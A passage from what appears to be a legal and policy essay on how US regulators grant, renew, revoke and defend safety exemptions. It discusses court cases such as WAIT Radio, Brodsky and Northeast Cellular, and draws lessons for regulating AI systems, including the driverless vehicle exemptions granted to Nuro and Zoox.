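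| Incident reporting | A company renewing a hazardous-materials permit must describe its incidents and, if it knows them, the number of shipments | Few people report, as with hydroxychloroquine |
| Expiry and renewal | An emergency pipeline permit lasts at most 60 days | Renewal becomes automatic |
| Inspection | PHMSA checks whether pipeline operators are following their permits | The regulator has too few inspectors |
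| Revocation | The FDA withdraws an authorisation once the product no longer meets the criteria | The product is already in use |

Capping the scale of an exemption limits the total harm it can cause. Applicants for a radiation variance must state how long they want it to last and, where appropriate, how many units they want to make, and road-safety law limits how many exempt vehicles a manufacturer may sell. A cap on copies may do little to limit harm from software, because one copy can serve millions of people. An AI regulator would do better to limit the number of users, the places where the system operates or the kinds of task it performs.

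Pipeline permits define their scope in detail. The operator must give the start and end of the affected pipe, its age, material and coating, its leak history, and how near it runs to populated areas. An operator that wants the same relief elsewhere has to apply again. An AI developer could similarly specify the model version, the tools the model can use and the setting.

The wording of a revocation power determines when an agency can use it. PHMSA can revoke a pipeline permit if federal law changes, the application was inaccurate, the holder breaks a material condition, or a "material change in conditions or circumstances" makes the permit unsafe. The holder normally has 30 days to respond, but PHMSA can act immediately to prevent significant harm. The FDA's power is broader, as it can also revoke an emergency authorisation whenever the criteria for issuing it are no longer met. That clearly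 covered the revocation for hydroxychloroquine, which the agency based partly on a reassessment of old evidence. The FDA's wording would suit AI better, because researchers often discover that a test of an AI system measured less than they had thought, and such a discovery is not obviously a change in circumstances.

### How long an exemption lasts

By law, a new permit to transport hazardous materials can last at most two years. Under the eCFR's *Hazardous Materials Program Procedures*, renewals last four years unless the permit sets a different term. The short first term gives PHMSA an early chance to correct a mistake, and renewal allows a longer period once a company has some experience.

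A company that wants a permit for a fixed period must also explain how it will comply with the ordinary rule when the period ends. No developer could honestly explain how it will comply with requirements that contradict each other. An expiry date on the shuttle's exemption would still be useful, because whoever wrote the specification would have to correct it by then or the shuttle would have to stop running.

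Pipeline permits have no general maximum length, but renewing one takes more work. The operator must apply 180 days before expiry and supply, where relevant, five years of data on leaks, corrosion surveys and internal inspections. PHMSA invites public comments on each renewal. It can grant an emergency permit without public comment, but can renew it only after public notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

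### Lapsing, or becoming the rule

A temporary exemption can end well by lapsing once nobody needs it. For example, PHMSA has permitted a single shipment of a seized explosive because moving it was safer than leaving it in a port, and the permit was no longer needed once the explosive arrived.

Products made under an exemption can stay in use after it ends, though. In August 2026 PHMSA decided that containers made under a special permit may still be used after the permit expires, as long as they meet its terms. A permit may expire because the manufacturer went out of business, which does not make a sound steel cylinder dangerous. If PHMSA terminates the permit for safety reasons, however, people must stop using the containers.

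An AI regulator could make the same distinction between expiry and termination, but it could enforce termination only while the developer controlled the system. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one whose weights people have downloaded, so a regulator should be much more cautious about exempting open-weight models.

An exemption can also end well when its terms become a general rule. In 2012 Congress told PHMSA to review each hazardous-materials permit within a year of its tenth anniversary. The agency must then either start writing the permit into the regulations or publish its reasons for not doing so. It considers the safety record, how widely the permit could apply and whether its terms would work as a rule. PHMSA (2016) announced that it was adopting 96 permits at once, after adopting 94 in the previous eight years.

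Federal rules limit the pressure in a gas pipeline partly according to how many buildings stand within 220 yards of it. When a town grows towards a pipe, the operator may have to lower the pressure, test the pipe or replace it. For more than two decades PHMSA gave operators special permits to keep the old pressure if they inspected and maintained the pipe more thoroughly. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) made this option available to all operators with eligible pipe, and estimated that the change would save $461 million a year.

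The new rule kept conditions modelled on those in the permits. It excludes bare pipe and pipe with certain histories of cracking, and gives operators 24 months to complete the initial tests and repairs. The rule also makes withdrawal of the exemption automatic: a segment loses the option if the body of the pipe leaks or ruptures in service.

### When renewal becomes routine

Before PHMSA wrote six cargo tank permits into its regulations, more than 10,000 companies and other parties held them, according to PHMSA (2015). The permits were in effect general rules, but newcomers who read the regulations would not have found the terms that thousands of their competitors were using, and each holder had to keep renewing. At PHMSA's recent estimate of about $2,200 per renewal, including the government's time, 10,000 separate renewals would cost $22 million.

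An expiry date protects people only if the regulator reassesses safety before renewing. Such reassessments might have justified the paperwork, but the Inspector General's audit had found adequate safety evaluations for only one of the 38 renewals it examined.

PHMSA has since relaxed its renewal deadline. Until September 2026, a company had to apply at least 60 days before its hazardous-materials permit expired to be sure that the permit would stay valid during the review. It can now apply as late as the last day, and the permit stays valid until PHMSA decides. Rail and transport unions objected that this would weaken accountability and leave less time for scrutiny. PHMSA answered that electronic filing had made the 60 days unnecessary, that it had judged the permit's safety when first granting it, and that it also relies on incident reports and inspections.

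The first of those answers is reasonable, since filing late doesn't make a company more dangerous. The second is weaker, because the original safety judgement may be out of date and the public isn't invited to comment on these renewals. If PHMSA takes a year to decide, a two-year permit becomes a three-year one. A regulator could prevent this by letting the old permit continue for only a fixed time.

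The best defence of repeated renewal is a long safe record. PHMSA granted the pipeline permits to more than 45 operators, and no pipe covered by one has ever failed. However, serious pipeline failures are rare, so the record cannot rule out a small added risk. The internal inspections are probably better evidence, because they can reveal corrosion and cracks before a pipe fails. The record also comes from pipes that met the permits' conditions, so it would not justify dropping those conditions.

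If an exemption has a safe record, it is usually better to revise the rule, as ACUS suggests for routine exemptions, than to keep renewing the exemption. Renewal makes more sense when the circumstances are unusual. For example, PHMSA has let small airlines fly certain dangerous goods to remote places that no other transport can reach, and a national rule allowing this would do little for anyone else.

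## What courts require when an exemption is granted or refused

A petitioner can usually ask a court to review a refusal, and an opponent can sometimes ask a court to review a grant. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general US statute on how agencies act, a court sets aside decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Judges check whether the agency had the power to act, followed its own standard and gave sensible reasons, but they do not decide for themselves whether a substitute is safe. They can therefore uphold a doubtful decision that the agency explained carefully and set aside a better one that it did not explain.

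Many of the leading cases concern radio stations and telephone companies, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates. Courts apply the same principles to safety regulators, although they tend to defer more when the dispute is technical.

### A radio station that wanted to broadcast after dark

In the 1960s the Chicago radio station WAIT had to go off the air at sunset. AM signals travel much further at night, when the upper atmosphere reflects them. The FCC reserved WAIT's frequency after dark for stations in the Fort Worth and Dallas area so that their signals could reach thinly populated regions with no local service. WAIT asked for a waiver and proposed an antenna that would point its signal away from those regions. It argued that broadcasting at night with this antenna would break the rule without defeating its purpose.

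The FCC returned the application as unacceptable, partly because the station would be violating the rules without a waiver. In *WAIT Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1969), Judge Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit pointed out that this is true of everyone who asks for one. The court sent the case back for the FCC to give better reasons. The FCC had also faulted WAIT for not attacking the whole policy of reserved frequencies. Leventhal held that this misunderstood what a waiver is, because a party that asks for one accepts that the general rule is valid. The shuttle's operator could likewise agree that R2 is a good rule for buses in general and still ask to be excused from it.

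Leventhal called the waiver procedure a "safety valve". An agency can govern a complicated field through general rules partly because people with unusual circumstances can ask for relief, and an agency that enforces its rules without such a procedure may be in legal difficulty. A petitioner who makes clear claims and supports them with data is entitled to a "hard look". But any waiver must be granted under a stated standard, preferably one written into a rule, so that the agency cannot favour whomever it likes. The FCC now has such a rule for wireless licences. It may waive a requirement if applying it would not serve its purpose and the waiver would be in the public interest, or if unusual facts would make the requirement unfair, unduly burdensome or contrary to the public interest.

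Judge Danaher dissented because he thought the FCC had already taken a hard look and WAIT had failed to make its case. By WAIT's own figures, the station would interfere with reception across about 70,700 square miles, where more than two million people lived. Chicago already had more than 25 AM stations. Danaher had a point about the burden of proof, but the FCC had not made his argument in its published opinion, and a court reviews the reasons the agency gave.

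The FCC refused again in 1970, this time with a full explanation, and Leventhal upheld the refusal in the D.C. Circuit's *WAIT Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1972). WAIT would have brought a 26th night-time service to Chicago but deprived listeners elsewhere of a third or fourth. The FCC also wanted to keep the frequency free for future use, and a station in Maine that could reach people with no service had already asked for it. WAIT offered to give up its waiver if a better use appeared. The court accepted the FCC's answer that such a waiver would create a vested interest and be hard to take back.

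The FCC had given New York City's station WNYC a special exemption to broadcast at night, and those broadcasts interfered with a Minneapolis station. The dispute had been before the FCC since 1954 when it ended the exemption, according to the D.C. Circuit's *City of New York Municipal Broadcasting System v. Federal Communications Commission*.

Courts rarely overturn a well-explained refusal. The FCC had a three-part test for waiving the minimum distance between stations. In *Press Communications LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that passing the test only allows the FCC to consider a waiver, and that nobody is entitled to one.

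That could leave a petitioner stuck when requirements contradict each other. A regulator might refuse relief from R1 because stopping quickly matters, from R2 because passengers fall, and from R3 because slow vehicles cause collisions. Each refusal could look reasonable alone, but together they would prohibit the shuttle from running. The operator would do better to file one petition covering the whole minimal conflict set, because a court could then ask whether the regulator had considered it. The regulator could still answer that no shuttle should run on that road.

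### When a court strikes down a grant

In 1986 the FCC held a lottery for a licence to run a mobile telephone service in Portland, Maine. The winner had 30 days to prove it could pay for the system. It submitted a letter offering $3 million from a lender connected to NYNEX, a large telephone company that was also one of the winner's partners. The rules required the letter to set out the terms of the loan and show that the lender had assessed the borrower's creditworthiness. The letter did neither, but the FCC waived these requirements because it knew NYNEX well and had no doubt about the financing.

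In *Northeast Cellular Telephone Company, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1990), two losers of the lottery sued, and the D.C. Circuit cancelled the waiver. Under the court's test, an agency must identify special circumstances that justify departing from the rule and explain why doing so serves the public interest. The FCC may well have been right that NYNEX could pay, but the court called its standard "we-know-it-when-we-see-it" because the agency had not said what it knew about the lender or which facts would qualify another company for the same treatment.

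The court also cited its 1985 decision in *Airmark v. FAA*, in which it vacated several exemptions because the FAA had applied its five published criteria for them haphazardly. An agency that has set a standard must therefore apply it evenly. An AI regulator might accept a famous laboratory's assurances where it would demand evidence from a start-up, and a rival could sue over that.

*NetworkIP, LLC and Network Enhanced Telecom, LLP v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2008) shows that a good purpose does not justify a waiver without special circumstances. A company collecting money for payphone owners filed a complaint on the last possible day. Its lawyers had taken the filing fee from an out-of-date printed book, so the payment was $5 short for each defendant. The company filed properly about two weeks later, and the FCC waived the deadline because the public benefits when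 payphone owners are paid.

The court reluctantly held that the waiver was arbitrary, which put about nine months of the damages period at risk. It agreed that paying the owners was in the public interest, but considered carelessness and bad luck too common to count as special circumstances. The court reasoned that if an agency could waive a rule whenever it thought the public would benefit, it could excuse the parties it liked and hold the others to the deadline.

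Joint infeasibility should pass this test more easily than a lawyer's mistake, because a petitioner can state exactly which requirements conflict and for which systems. If every developer faces the same conflict, the circumstance is less special, which is another reason to correct the specification.

Courts can uphold an exemption on little evidence if the agency has a standard for granting it. Rupert Murdoch's company Fox wanted to buy television stations in New York and Chicago, where he owned newspapers, and FCC rules barred anyone from owning both in the same area. The FCC gave Fox a two-year waiver to sell the papers, reasoning that a forced sale would fetch too low a price. Fox's main new evidence was a statement from an investment banker who sat on its own board. The D.C. Circuit called Fox's showing "nothing to crow about" but upheld the waiver in *Health and Medicine Policy Research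 Group v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986). The FCC had said in advance that it might allow time to avoid a distress sale, and it had accepted in an earlier case that newspapers are hard to sell.

Fox's evidence was arguably weaker than the FCC's knowledge of NYNEX. Judicial review is therefore better at preventing favouritism than at catching exemptions based on weak evidence, and an AI regulator would need its own technical reviewers to catch those exemptions.

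### Why it is harder to challenge a decision not to enforce

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection sued the FDA after it refused their request to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Courts can review such a decision if Congress meant to limit the agency's choice and supplied standards for judging it.

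The court reasoned that an agency cannot pursue every breach and must weigh its budget, its chances of success and its other priorities, which judges are poorly placed to do for it. An agency that declines to act also does not use its power to coerce anyone. A court would still need a standard for deciding which breaches the agency should have pursued, even if, as the prisoners might have replied, doing nothing can be as dangerous as acting.

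An exemption usually comes with such a standard. The NRC's rule, for example, requires special circumstances and no undue risk, and the agency has to publish or at least record its reasons for finding that a petitioner qualifies, so a court can compare those reasons with the rule. A Justice Department brief describes a contrasting case, in which opponents asked the NRC to enforce its rules and a court of appeals dismissed their challenge, finding no adequate standard in either the Atomic Energy Act or the agency's regulations.

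The difference gives regulators a reason to avoid formal exemptions. If an AI regulator quietly ignored a shuttle's breach of R2, the passengers' group would probably have no case, but it could challenge a published exemption. A legislature could remove that incentive by requiring the regulator either to enforce a safety requirement or to grant a reasoned exemption within a set time.

Courts can usually review government decisions, and the Supreme Court has called the exception "very narrow", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion*. The government is nevertheless defending the president's Clean Air Act exemptions by arguing that courts cannot review them.

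### Variances that correct the rule

Under the Clean Water Act, EPA sets pollution limits for whole industries, based on what suitable technology can achieve. In 1977 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA could do this if it made some allowance for differences between plants. EPA did so through a variance for plants with "fundamentally different factors" from those it had considered when it wrote the limits.

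In the Supreme Court's *Environmental Protection Agency v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980), mining and quarrying companies argued that EPA also had to consider whether a plant could afford to comply. The court disagreed, without dissent. Congress had expected the limits to force some plants to close. A plant could seek a variance because its compliance costs were unusually high, but not because it lacked the money to pay them. The variance let EPA correct its mistakes about a plant without reopening Congress's choices about who should bear the cost.

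EPA's *Steam Electric Power Generating Point Source Category; Amendment to BPT Variance Clause* (1980) similarly did not let a power station get a variance by showing that its discharge did little harm to the water it entered. This differs from the exemptions that depend on a rule's purpose because Congress had chosen to require good technology everywhere instead of arguing about the condition of each river.

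The argument arose again, over toxic pollutants, in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1985). The Act said that EPA may not "modify" certain requirements for these pollutants, but the Justice Department (1984) argued that EPA could still grant variances to factories that send toxic waste into public sewers. The Supreme Court agreed, five to four. The majority reasoned that a plant receives this kind of variance because EPA overlooked something important and should have put the plant in a category of its own, so the variance does not excuse the plant from a correct limit.

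Justice Marshall answered in dissent that EPA should then create the new category by rulemaking. He feared a return to setting limits plant by plant, which Congress had rejected. A new category covers every similar plant, and EPA can hold them all to what the best of them achieves. With a variance, EPA looks mainly at the plant that applied, so that plant has less reason to match its cleanest competitor.

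Congress largely accepted the majority's result in 1987 but added safeguards. A plant must normally apply within 180 days after the limit is set and rely on information it submitted during the rulemaking, unless it had no reasonable chance to do so. The new limit may be no looser than the difference justifies. These conditions encourage companies to raise problems while everyone can still comment on the rule.

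This is a promising model for conflicts between formal requirements. R1, R2 and R3 might each contain a different number if their drafters had known about the other two, so a variance would correct an oversight. Marshall's objection would also apply. If many shuttles use fast roads, the regulator should write a requirement for all of them, or each operator will argue for whatever requirement its own brakes can meet.

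### Indian Point and the 24-minute fire barrier

Indian Point 3 was a nuclear reactor north of New York City. After a serious fire at an Alabama nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had tightened its rules so that a single fire could not destroy both sets of a reactor's shutdown equipment. A plant could comply by enclosing one set in a barrier that resisted fire for an hour, if it also had detectors and automatic fire suppression. Indian Point used a barrier material called Hemyc, rated for one hour. In 2005 the NRC reported that Hemyc shrank in tests and did not last the hour.

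Entergy, the plant's operator, admitted in June 2006 that it was not in compliance and began hourly fire patrols. In July it asked for an exemption that would require only 30 minutes of protection in two areas. By August 2007 it had concluded that it could not guarantee 30 minutes in one of those areas, and it asked for 24 minutes there.

The NRC granted the exemption on 28 September 2007. It reasoned that the rule's purpose did not require a full hour, since the two areas contained little that could start or feed a fire and had other protection. An engineer supporting the opponents called the 24-minute estimate "entirely unrealistic" and objected to letting a low chance of fire offset the damage a fire could do. The NRC was not always lenient with the plant, as its staff had recommended granting only eight of 26 exemptions that Indian Point 3 had requested after the rules took effect.

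The public had no chance to comment. On the day it granted the exemption, the NRC published an environmental assessment with a finding of no significant effect. New York's attorney general objected the same day. State assemblyman Richard Brodsky and two environmental groups later asked for a hearing, and the NRC replied only that the law did not entitle them to one.

The law sends challenges to reactor licensing decisions directly to a court of appeals, so the exemption's opponents sued in the Second Circuit, which covers New York. In 2009 that court held that an exemption is not a licensing decision. The opponents had to start again in a district court, where they lost in 2011.

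The challengers won one point on appeal, in the Second Circuit's *Brodsky v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n* (2013). Regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act required agencies to involve the public in environmental assessments as far as practicable. The NRC had had more than a year to do so, and its records contained no explanation of why it had not. It argued that the request had caused no public controversy, but the court replied that people could hardly object to a request they had not heard about. The court gave the NRC and the district court 120 days for the NRC either to explain why public comment had been inappropriate or impracticable, or to resolve the problem in some other way. The judges stressed that they were not setting a general rule about public participation.

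In a companion order, also titled *Brodsky v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2013), the court rejected all of the opponents' other claims. It held that the NRC's power to make rules includes the power to grant exemptions from them, that the opponents had no right to a hearing, and that the NRC had adequately supported its findings.

The NRC chose to ask for comments and received 135 submissions, most of them opposed. In August 2013 it left the exemption unchanged. According to the NRC's *Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc., Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit 3* (2013), the agency treated the safety objections as outside the scope of an environmental consultation but answered them in a separate document. The district court again ruled for the NRC. In his last appeal, Brodsky argued that the agency had ignored comments about terrorism. He lost in the Second Circuit's *Brodsky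 v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), partly because he had dropped that argument from his first appeal.

The exemption stayed in force throughout. By the time the public could comment, the plant had relied on it for more than five years, and the NRC was reconsidering a decision it had spent those years defending in court. Comments might have changed little in 2007 either, but the agency could then have demanded a better barrier without admitting a mistake.

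An opponent would find it harder to win even this much today. The NRC has since excluded many exemptions from environmental assessment. The White House council that wrote the public participation regulations withdrew them in 2025. That year the Supreme Court also told judges, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, to defer substantially to agencies about the content of environmental reviews. Opponents of an AI exemption should therefore not have to depend on environmental law for a chance to comment, and the AI statute could guarantee them one.

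### Who can sue, and what they can win

To have standing to sue in federal court, a person must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. A petitioner whose request an agency refused can normally show this easily. A competitor may also qualify, as the losers of the Portland lottery did. People who fear an accident have more difficulty, because they must show that the exemption itself creates a real risk to them.

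The Supreme Court applied these requirements strictly in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The FDA had relaxed its conditions on the abortion drug mifepristone, and doctors who opposed abortion sued. The court unanimously held that they lacked standing because they neither prescribed nor used the drug and could not show that the change would injure them. Someone who lives on the shuttle's route might meet this test. A person worried that an exempted AI system could help terrorists make a weapon probably would not, because the danger is spread over everyone and depends on what other people do. Exemptions that could harm the most people might therefore be the hardest to challenge.

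A petitioner who successfully challenges a refusal usually gets a new decision, not an exemption. WAIT asked the D.C. Circuit to order the FCC to grant its application, but the FCC eventually refused again with better reasons. If an opponent successfully challenges a grant, the court may vacate the exemption. But courts sometimes leave a flawed decision in force while the agency fixes it, particularly if the flaw looks fixable and vacating the decision would be disruptive.

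When requirements contradict each other, vacating an exemption from one of them would make compliance impossible. A plant that loses an ordinary exemption can go back to obeying the rule, but if a court struck down the shuttle's exemption from R2, all three requirements would apply again and no shuttle could meet them. The service would have to stop until the regulator made a new decision. That might be the right result if the shuttle was dangerous, but the court would need to know that vacating the exemption would stop the service.

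Court review can also come too late. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the Fox waiver in December 1986, about a year after the FCC granted it. By then Murdoch had sold the Chicago newspaper, so that part of the case was moot. The Indian Point dispute lasted more than eight years. The Tenth Circuit (2014) was still considering a 2007 FCC waiver when challengers wanted it to undo a radio frequency auction held under the waiver in early 2008.

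AI developers replace their models far faster than this. A court can suspend an exemption while it hears a case, but the challenger must normally show that it is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without the suspension. A legislature could help by setting a short deadline for review, or by delaying each exemption for a few weeks so that opponents could ask a court to suspend it.

### After *Loper Bright*

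For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although an agency's view can still persuade them. Earlier rulings that relied on the old approach, such as *Chemical Manufacturers*, remain binding unless there is a special reason to overturn them.

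The change matters most in disputes about the limits of an agency's power to exempt, as in the coal-mine cases. It matters less when Congress has left a judgement to the regulator, such as whether a drinking-water variance would create an unreasonable risk to health. A court can still check that the regulator considered the right factors and explained its conclusion, but it has no reason to choose the acceptable level of risk itself.

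Agencies keep more freedom in interpreting their own regulations. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a court may defer to an agency's reading if the regulation is truly ambiguous and the reading is reasonable and draws on the agency's expertise. Some of the most important tests for exemptions, including the NRC's "special circumstances" test, are in regulations.

*Loper Bright* also makes it riskier to rely on an implied power to exempt. The Second Circuit based the NRC's power on older precedents that did not depend on deference, so the implied powers of established agencies are probably safe. A new AI regulator would have no such precedents. If its statute did not mention exemptions, a developer could rely on an exemption for years before a court decided that the regulator never had the power to grant it. The statute should therefore expressly allow the regulator to relax a requirement that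 conflicts with others.

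## Exemptions granted to AI systems and proposals for AI waivers

Several regulators have already exempted AI systems from safety rules. Most of these rules assume that a person is at the controls, and the petitioners argued that they made no sense for a machine that drives itself. Lawmakers have since proposed much broader waiver programmes. Under one of them, a company could request a waiver from almost any federal regulation that hindered an AI product.

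### Four grounds for exempting a vehicle

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for American vehicles, and a manufacturer may not normally sell a vehicle that fails to meet them. *General exemptions* (49 U.S.C. 30113) lets the agency grant a temporary exemption if the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the safety law, and if the manufacturer qualifies on one of four grounds.

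| Ground | What NHTSA must find | Limit on numbers | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply | The manufacturer made no more than 10,000 vehicles in its latest production year | 3 years |
| New safety feature | The exemption would help to develop or test a feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months | 2 years |
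| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would help to develop or test the vehicle and would not "unreasonably lower" its safety | 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months | 2 years |
| Equal overall safety | The standard would keep a vehicle off the market that is at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption | 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months | 2 years |

The overall-safety ground allows a gain against one hazard to offset a loss against another, but the ground for new safety features requires a feature to match the particular standard it replaces. The hardship and low-emission grounds can allow some loss of safety. NHTSA must publish each application, take comments and give its reasons for any grant. To renew an exemption, a manufacturer must apply again and meet the same test.

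### Nuro's delivery robot

In October 2018, Nuro petitioned NHTSA to exempt the R2X, an electric delivery robot with a top speed of 25 mph, no seats and no steering wheel. NHTSA granted the exemption almost 16 months later, in *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020). The R2X was the first vehicle with an automated driving system to get an exemption under section 30113. The exemption removed the requirements for mirrors and a windscreen of approved glass, and allowed the reversing camera to keep showing a picture after the robot stopped reversing.

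NHTSA compared two almost identical versions of the robot, one that met these requirements and one that did not. Mirrors help a human driver see behind the vehicle, but the R2X's software used cameras and other sensors, so mirrors would have added no safety. They might have done slight harm, because they stick out and can hit a pedestrian or cyclist. The robot carried nobody, so it did not need a windscreen to protect the people inside and let a driver see out, or a limit on the camera picture to avoid distracting a driver.

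Nuro also argued that leaving out the heavy glass let it build a softer front that would injure pedestrians less. NHTSA gave this argument no credit because Nuro had supplied no data showing that the softer front worked. NHTSA still granted the petition because the three rules protected nobody on this vehicle.

Nuro had applied on the low-emission ground. Two groups that commented, one representing state motor vehicle officials, objected that mirrors and windscreens have nothing to do with an electric motor. NHTSA answered that the statute does not require a connection, and found that the robot also qualified on overall safety. A petitioner with a sensible case may therefore end up arguing whichever ground the statute offers.

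The comparison left out how well the robot drove. No federal standard covered the driving ability of software, and low-speed vehicles do not need manual controls, so Nuro could have put a driverless robot with mirrors and a windscreen on the market without an exemption. Both versions would have used the same software, so its quality did not affect the result. NHTSA said it might consider driving ability if a company sought exemption from many more standards.

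It dealt with the software through the terms of the exemption instead. Nuro had to:

- report any crash within 24 hours, and send detailed data within another seven days;
- report every 90 days on miles driven, software changes, traffic violations and sudden hard braking;
- stop every R2X if a cybersecurity incident could affect safety, and get NHTSA's approval before starting again;
- be able to order the whole fleet to stop safely;
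- keep ownership and control of the robots for as long as they lasted.

Nuro and a trade association wanted narrower reporting, for instance only on the features covered by the exemption. NHTSA refused because it wanted to oversee the driving system and learn from it. The reporting duties also lasted for the life of each robot, even though the permission to build robots expired after two years. This is a sensible precedent for AI because a product can stay in use long after the regulator has stopped reviewing it.

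### Zoox's robotaxi

In a June 2025 letter to manufacturers, NHTSA (2025) admitted that this process was too slow for driverless vehicles. The agency had been trying to write one fixed set of conditions for the whole life of a vehicle whose software kept changing. It said it would now publish fuller instructions for applicants and set operating conditions in letters it could update. It expected to decide most applications "within months rather than years".

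Zoox, which Amazon owns, makes a robotaxi with two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel. Zoox had originally declared that the vehicle met the federal standards, and NHTSA was investigating that claim. In August 2025, 60 days after Zoox asked, NHTSA (2025) allowed the vehicle to carry passengers in a demonstration programme. The agency used a separate power for research and demonstrations (49 U.S.C. 30114), which does not require a finding of equal safety. Zoox had to cover or remove any statement that its vehicles complied with the standards. NHTSA then closed the case, and its *Investigation* summary states that every Zoox vehicle of this kind still on public roads was running under an exemption.

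The letter contained 28 conditions. Zoox could not keep any fares. It could run no more than 50 vehicles at once until it had reported on a full month of driving and met the agency to discuss the results. The vehicles had to stay on approved roads in three areas and avoid heavy rain, fog, smoke and strong wind. A trained remote assistant had to be ready at all times to make a vehicle stop or pull over. The public copy leaves out confidential details, including all of condition 8, so outsiders can't fully judge how strict the terms were.

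NHTSA also anticipated that its conditions might conflict with safety, so it allows a vehicle to leave its approved route or operating conditions briefly when necessary to respond safely to a sudden emergency. This puts avoiding the emergency ahead of keeping to the route, a limited form of the ranking that the shuttle's specification lacked. Zoox must report any such deviation that put someone at risk, so NHTSA can check whether it was justified.

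One condition, a ban on driving in heavy smoke, soon proved hard for the software to follow. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox vehicle drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire, braked hard, steered away and stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox told the agency five days later, as the exemption required. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reports that Zoox then recalled its 105 vehicles for a software update because they might not detect heavy smoke. A vehicle cannot obey the ban if it cannot detect the smoke, so before relying on a condition of this kind, a regulator should ask for evidence that the system can tell when it applies. The reporting requirement worked much better than it had for hydroxychloroquine, perhaps because a single company could see everything its vehicles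 did.

Zoox needed a full exemption under section 30113 to charge fares. NHTSA (2026) published Zoox's application in March and took comments until 10 April. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption at the end of July on the ground of equal overall safety. The exemption lasts until 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, on defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glass and crash protection. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years but may not sell them to the public, and it still needs state and local approval to charge passengers.

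Zoox's case was harder than Nuro's because its vehicle carries people, who can be hurt if the brakes or crash protection are worse. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the software drove properly.

Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, describes the main conditions NHTSA set for Zoox. Trained remote assistants based in the United States must always be available, and the vehicles may not run in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox must report monthly on events such as lane departures, disclose major software releases and publish maps of where it operates. NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the permission at its discretion, and can order the whole fleet to stop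 if it identifies an imminent danger.

NHTSA grants permission to operate through an Operational Authorization, which it can expand as the technology matures, so the exemption need not go out of date when the software changes. However, the public comments only once, at the start, on an operation that may later become much larger. NHTSA could partly address this by publishing each proposed expansion and inviting short comments on the big ones.

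The cap on the number of vehicles slows the gathering of evidence. If each vehicle drives 50,000 miles a year, the 105 recalled vehicles would need about 51 years to complete the 270 million miles without a death needed to show that their death rate is below the national average. A fleet of 2,500 would need a little over two years. This is a good argument for letting a fleet grow in stages, provided the agency reviews the results before each stage.

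A bigger weakness is that the need for an exemption depends on the vehicle's physical design, not its software. A company that adds a driving system to an ordinary car and keeps the steering wheel and mirrors can meet every standard without an exemption. It therefore avoids the special conditions, although its software may be no better than Zoox's. Other federal powers, such as recalls, still apply. But a regulator that tries to control AI through exemptions will reach only the systems that happen to break an old rule.

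The agency is now rewriting those rules. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists standards it has proposed or intends to update, including all eight in Zoox's exemption except the one on glass. Once the updates are finished, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary". But the conditions about remote assistants and monthly reports would disappear along with the exemptions unless something replaced those conditions.

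NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first performance standards for automated driving, and Morrison expects the agency to develop standards before the Trump administration ends. In May 2026, a House committee published a draft bill that would require manufacturers to document why an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. That comparison would finally cover the software, but Baker Donelson reported that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled.

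### Warning triangles and delivery drones

A truck driver who stops on a highway must place reflective triangles or flares around the vehicle. A driverless truck has nobody on board to do this. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, and Waymo asked for an exemption that would let them and "other similarly situated companies" use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) denied the roadside warning exemption in December 2024. According to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*, the agency found that the application gave too little detail about the alternative devices and too little data to support an industry-wide exemption. It was not convinced by the companies' studies that approaching drivers got enough warning from the beacons, which are on the cab rather than on the road behind the truck, where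 triangles stand.

The companies had a fair point that their trucks could not follow the rule with no one on board. But the agency could have answered that Aurora was free to put a person in the truck, much as the shuttle's operator could add seats.

FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking's triangle-shaped problem goes to court* reports that Aurora had asked for a five-year exemption and, in January 2025, challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit as arbitrary and capricious. The companies argued that they had much better data for their beacons than the government had for its triangles. They may be right, because the triangle rule is old, but the law puts the burden on the party seeking an exemption.

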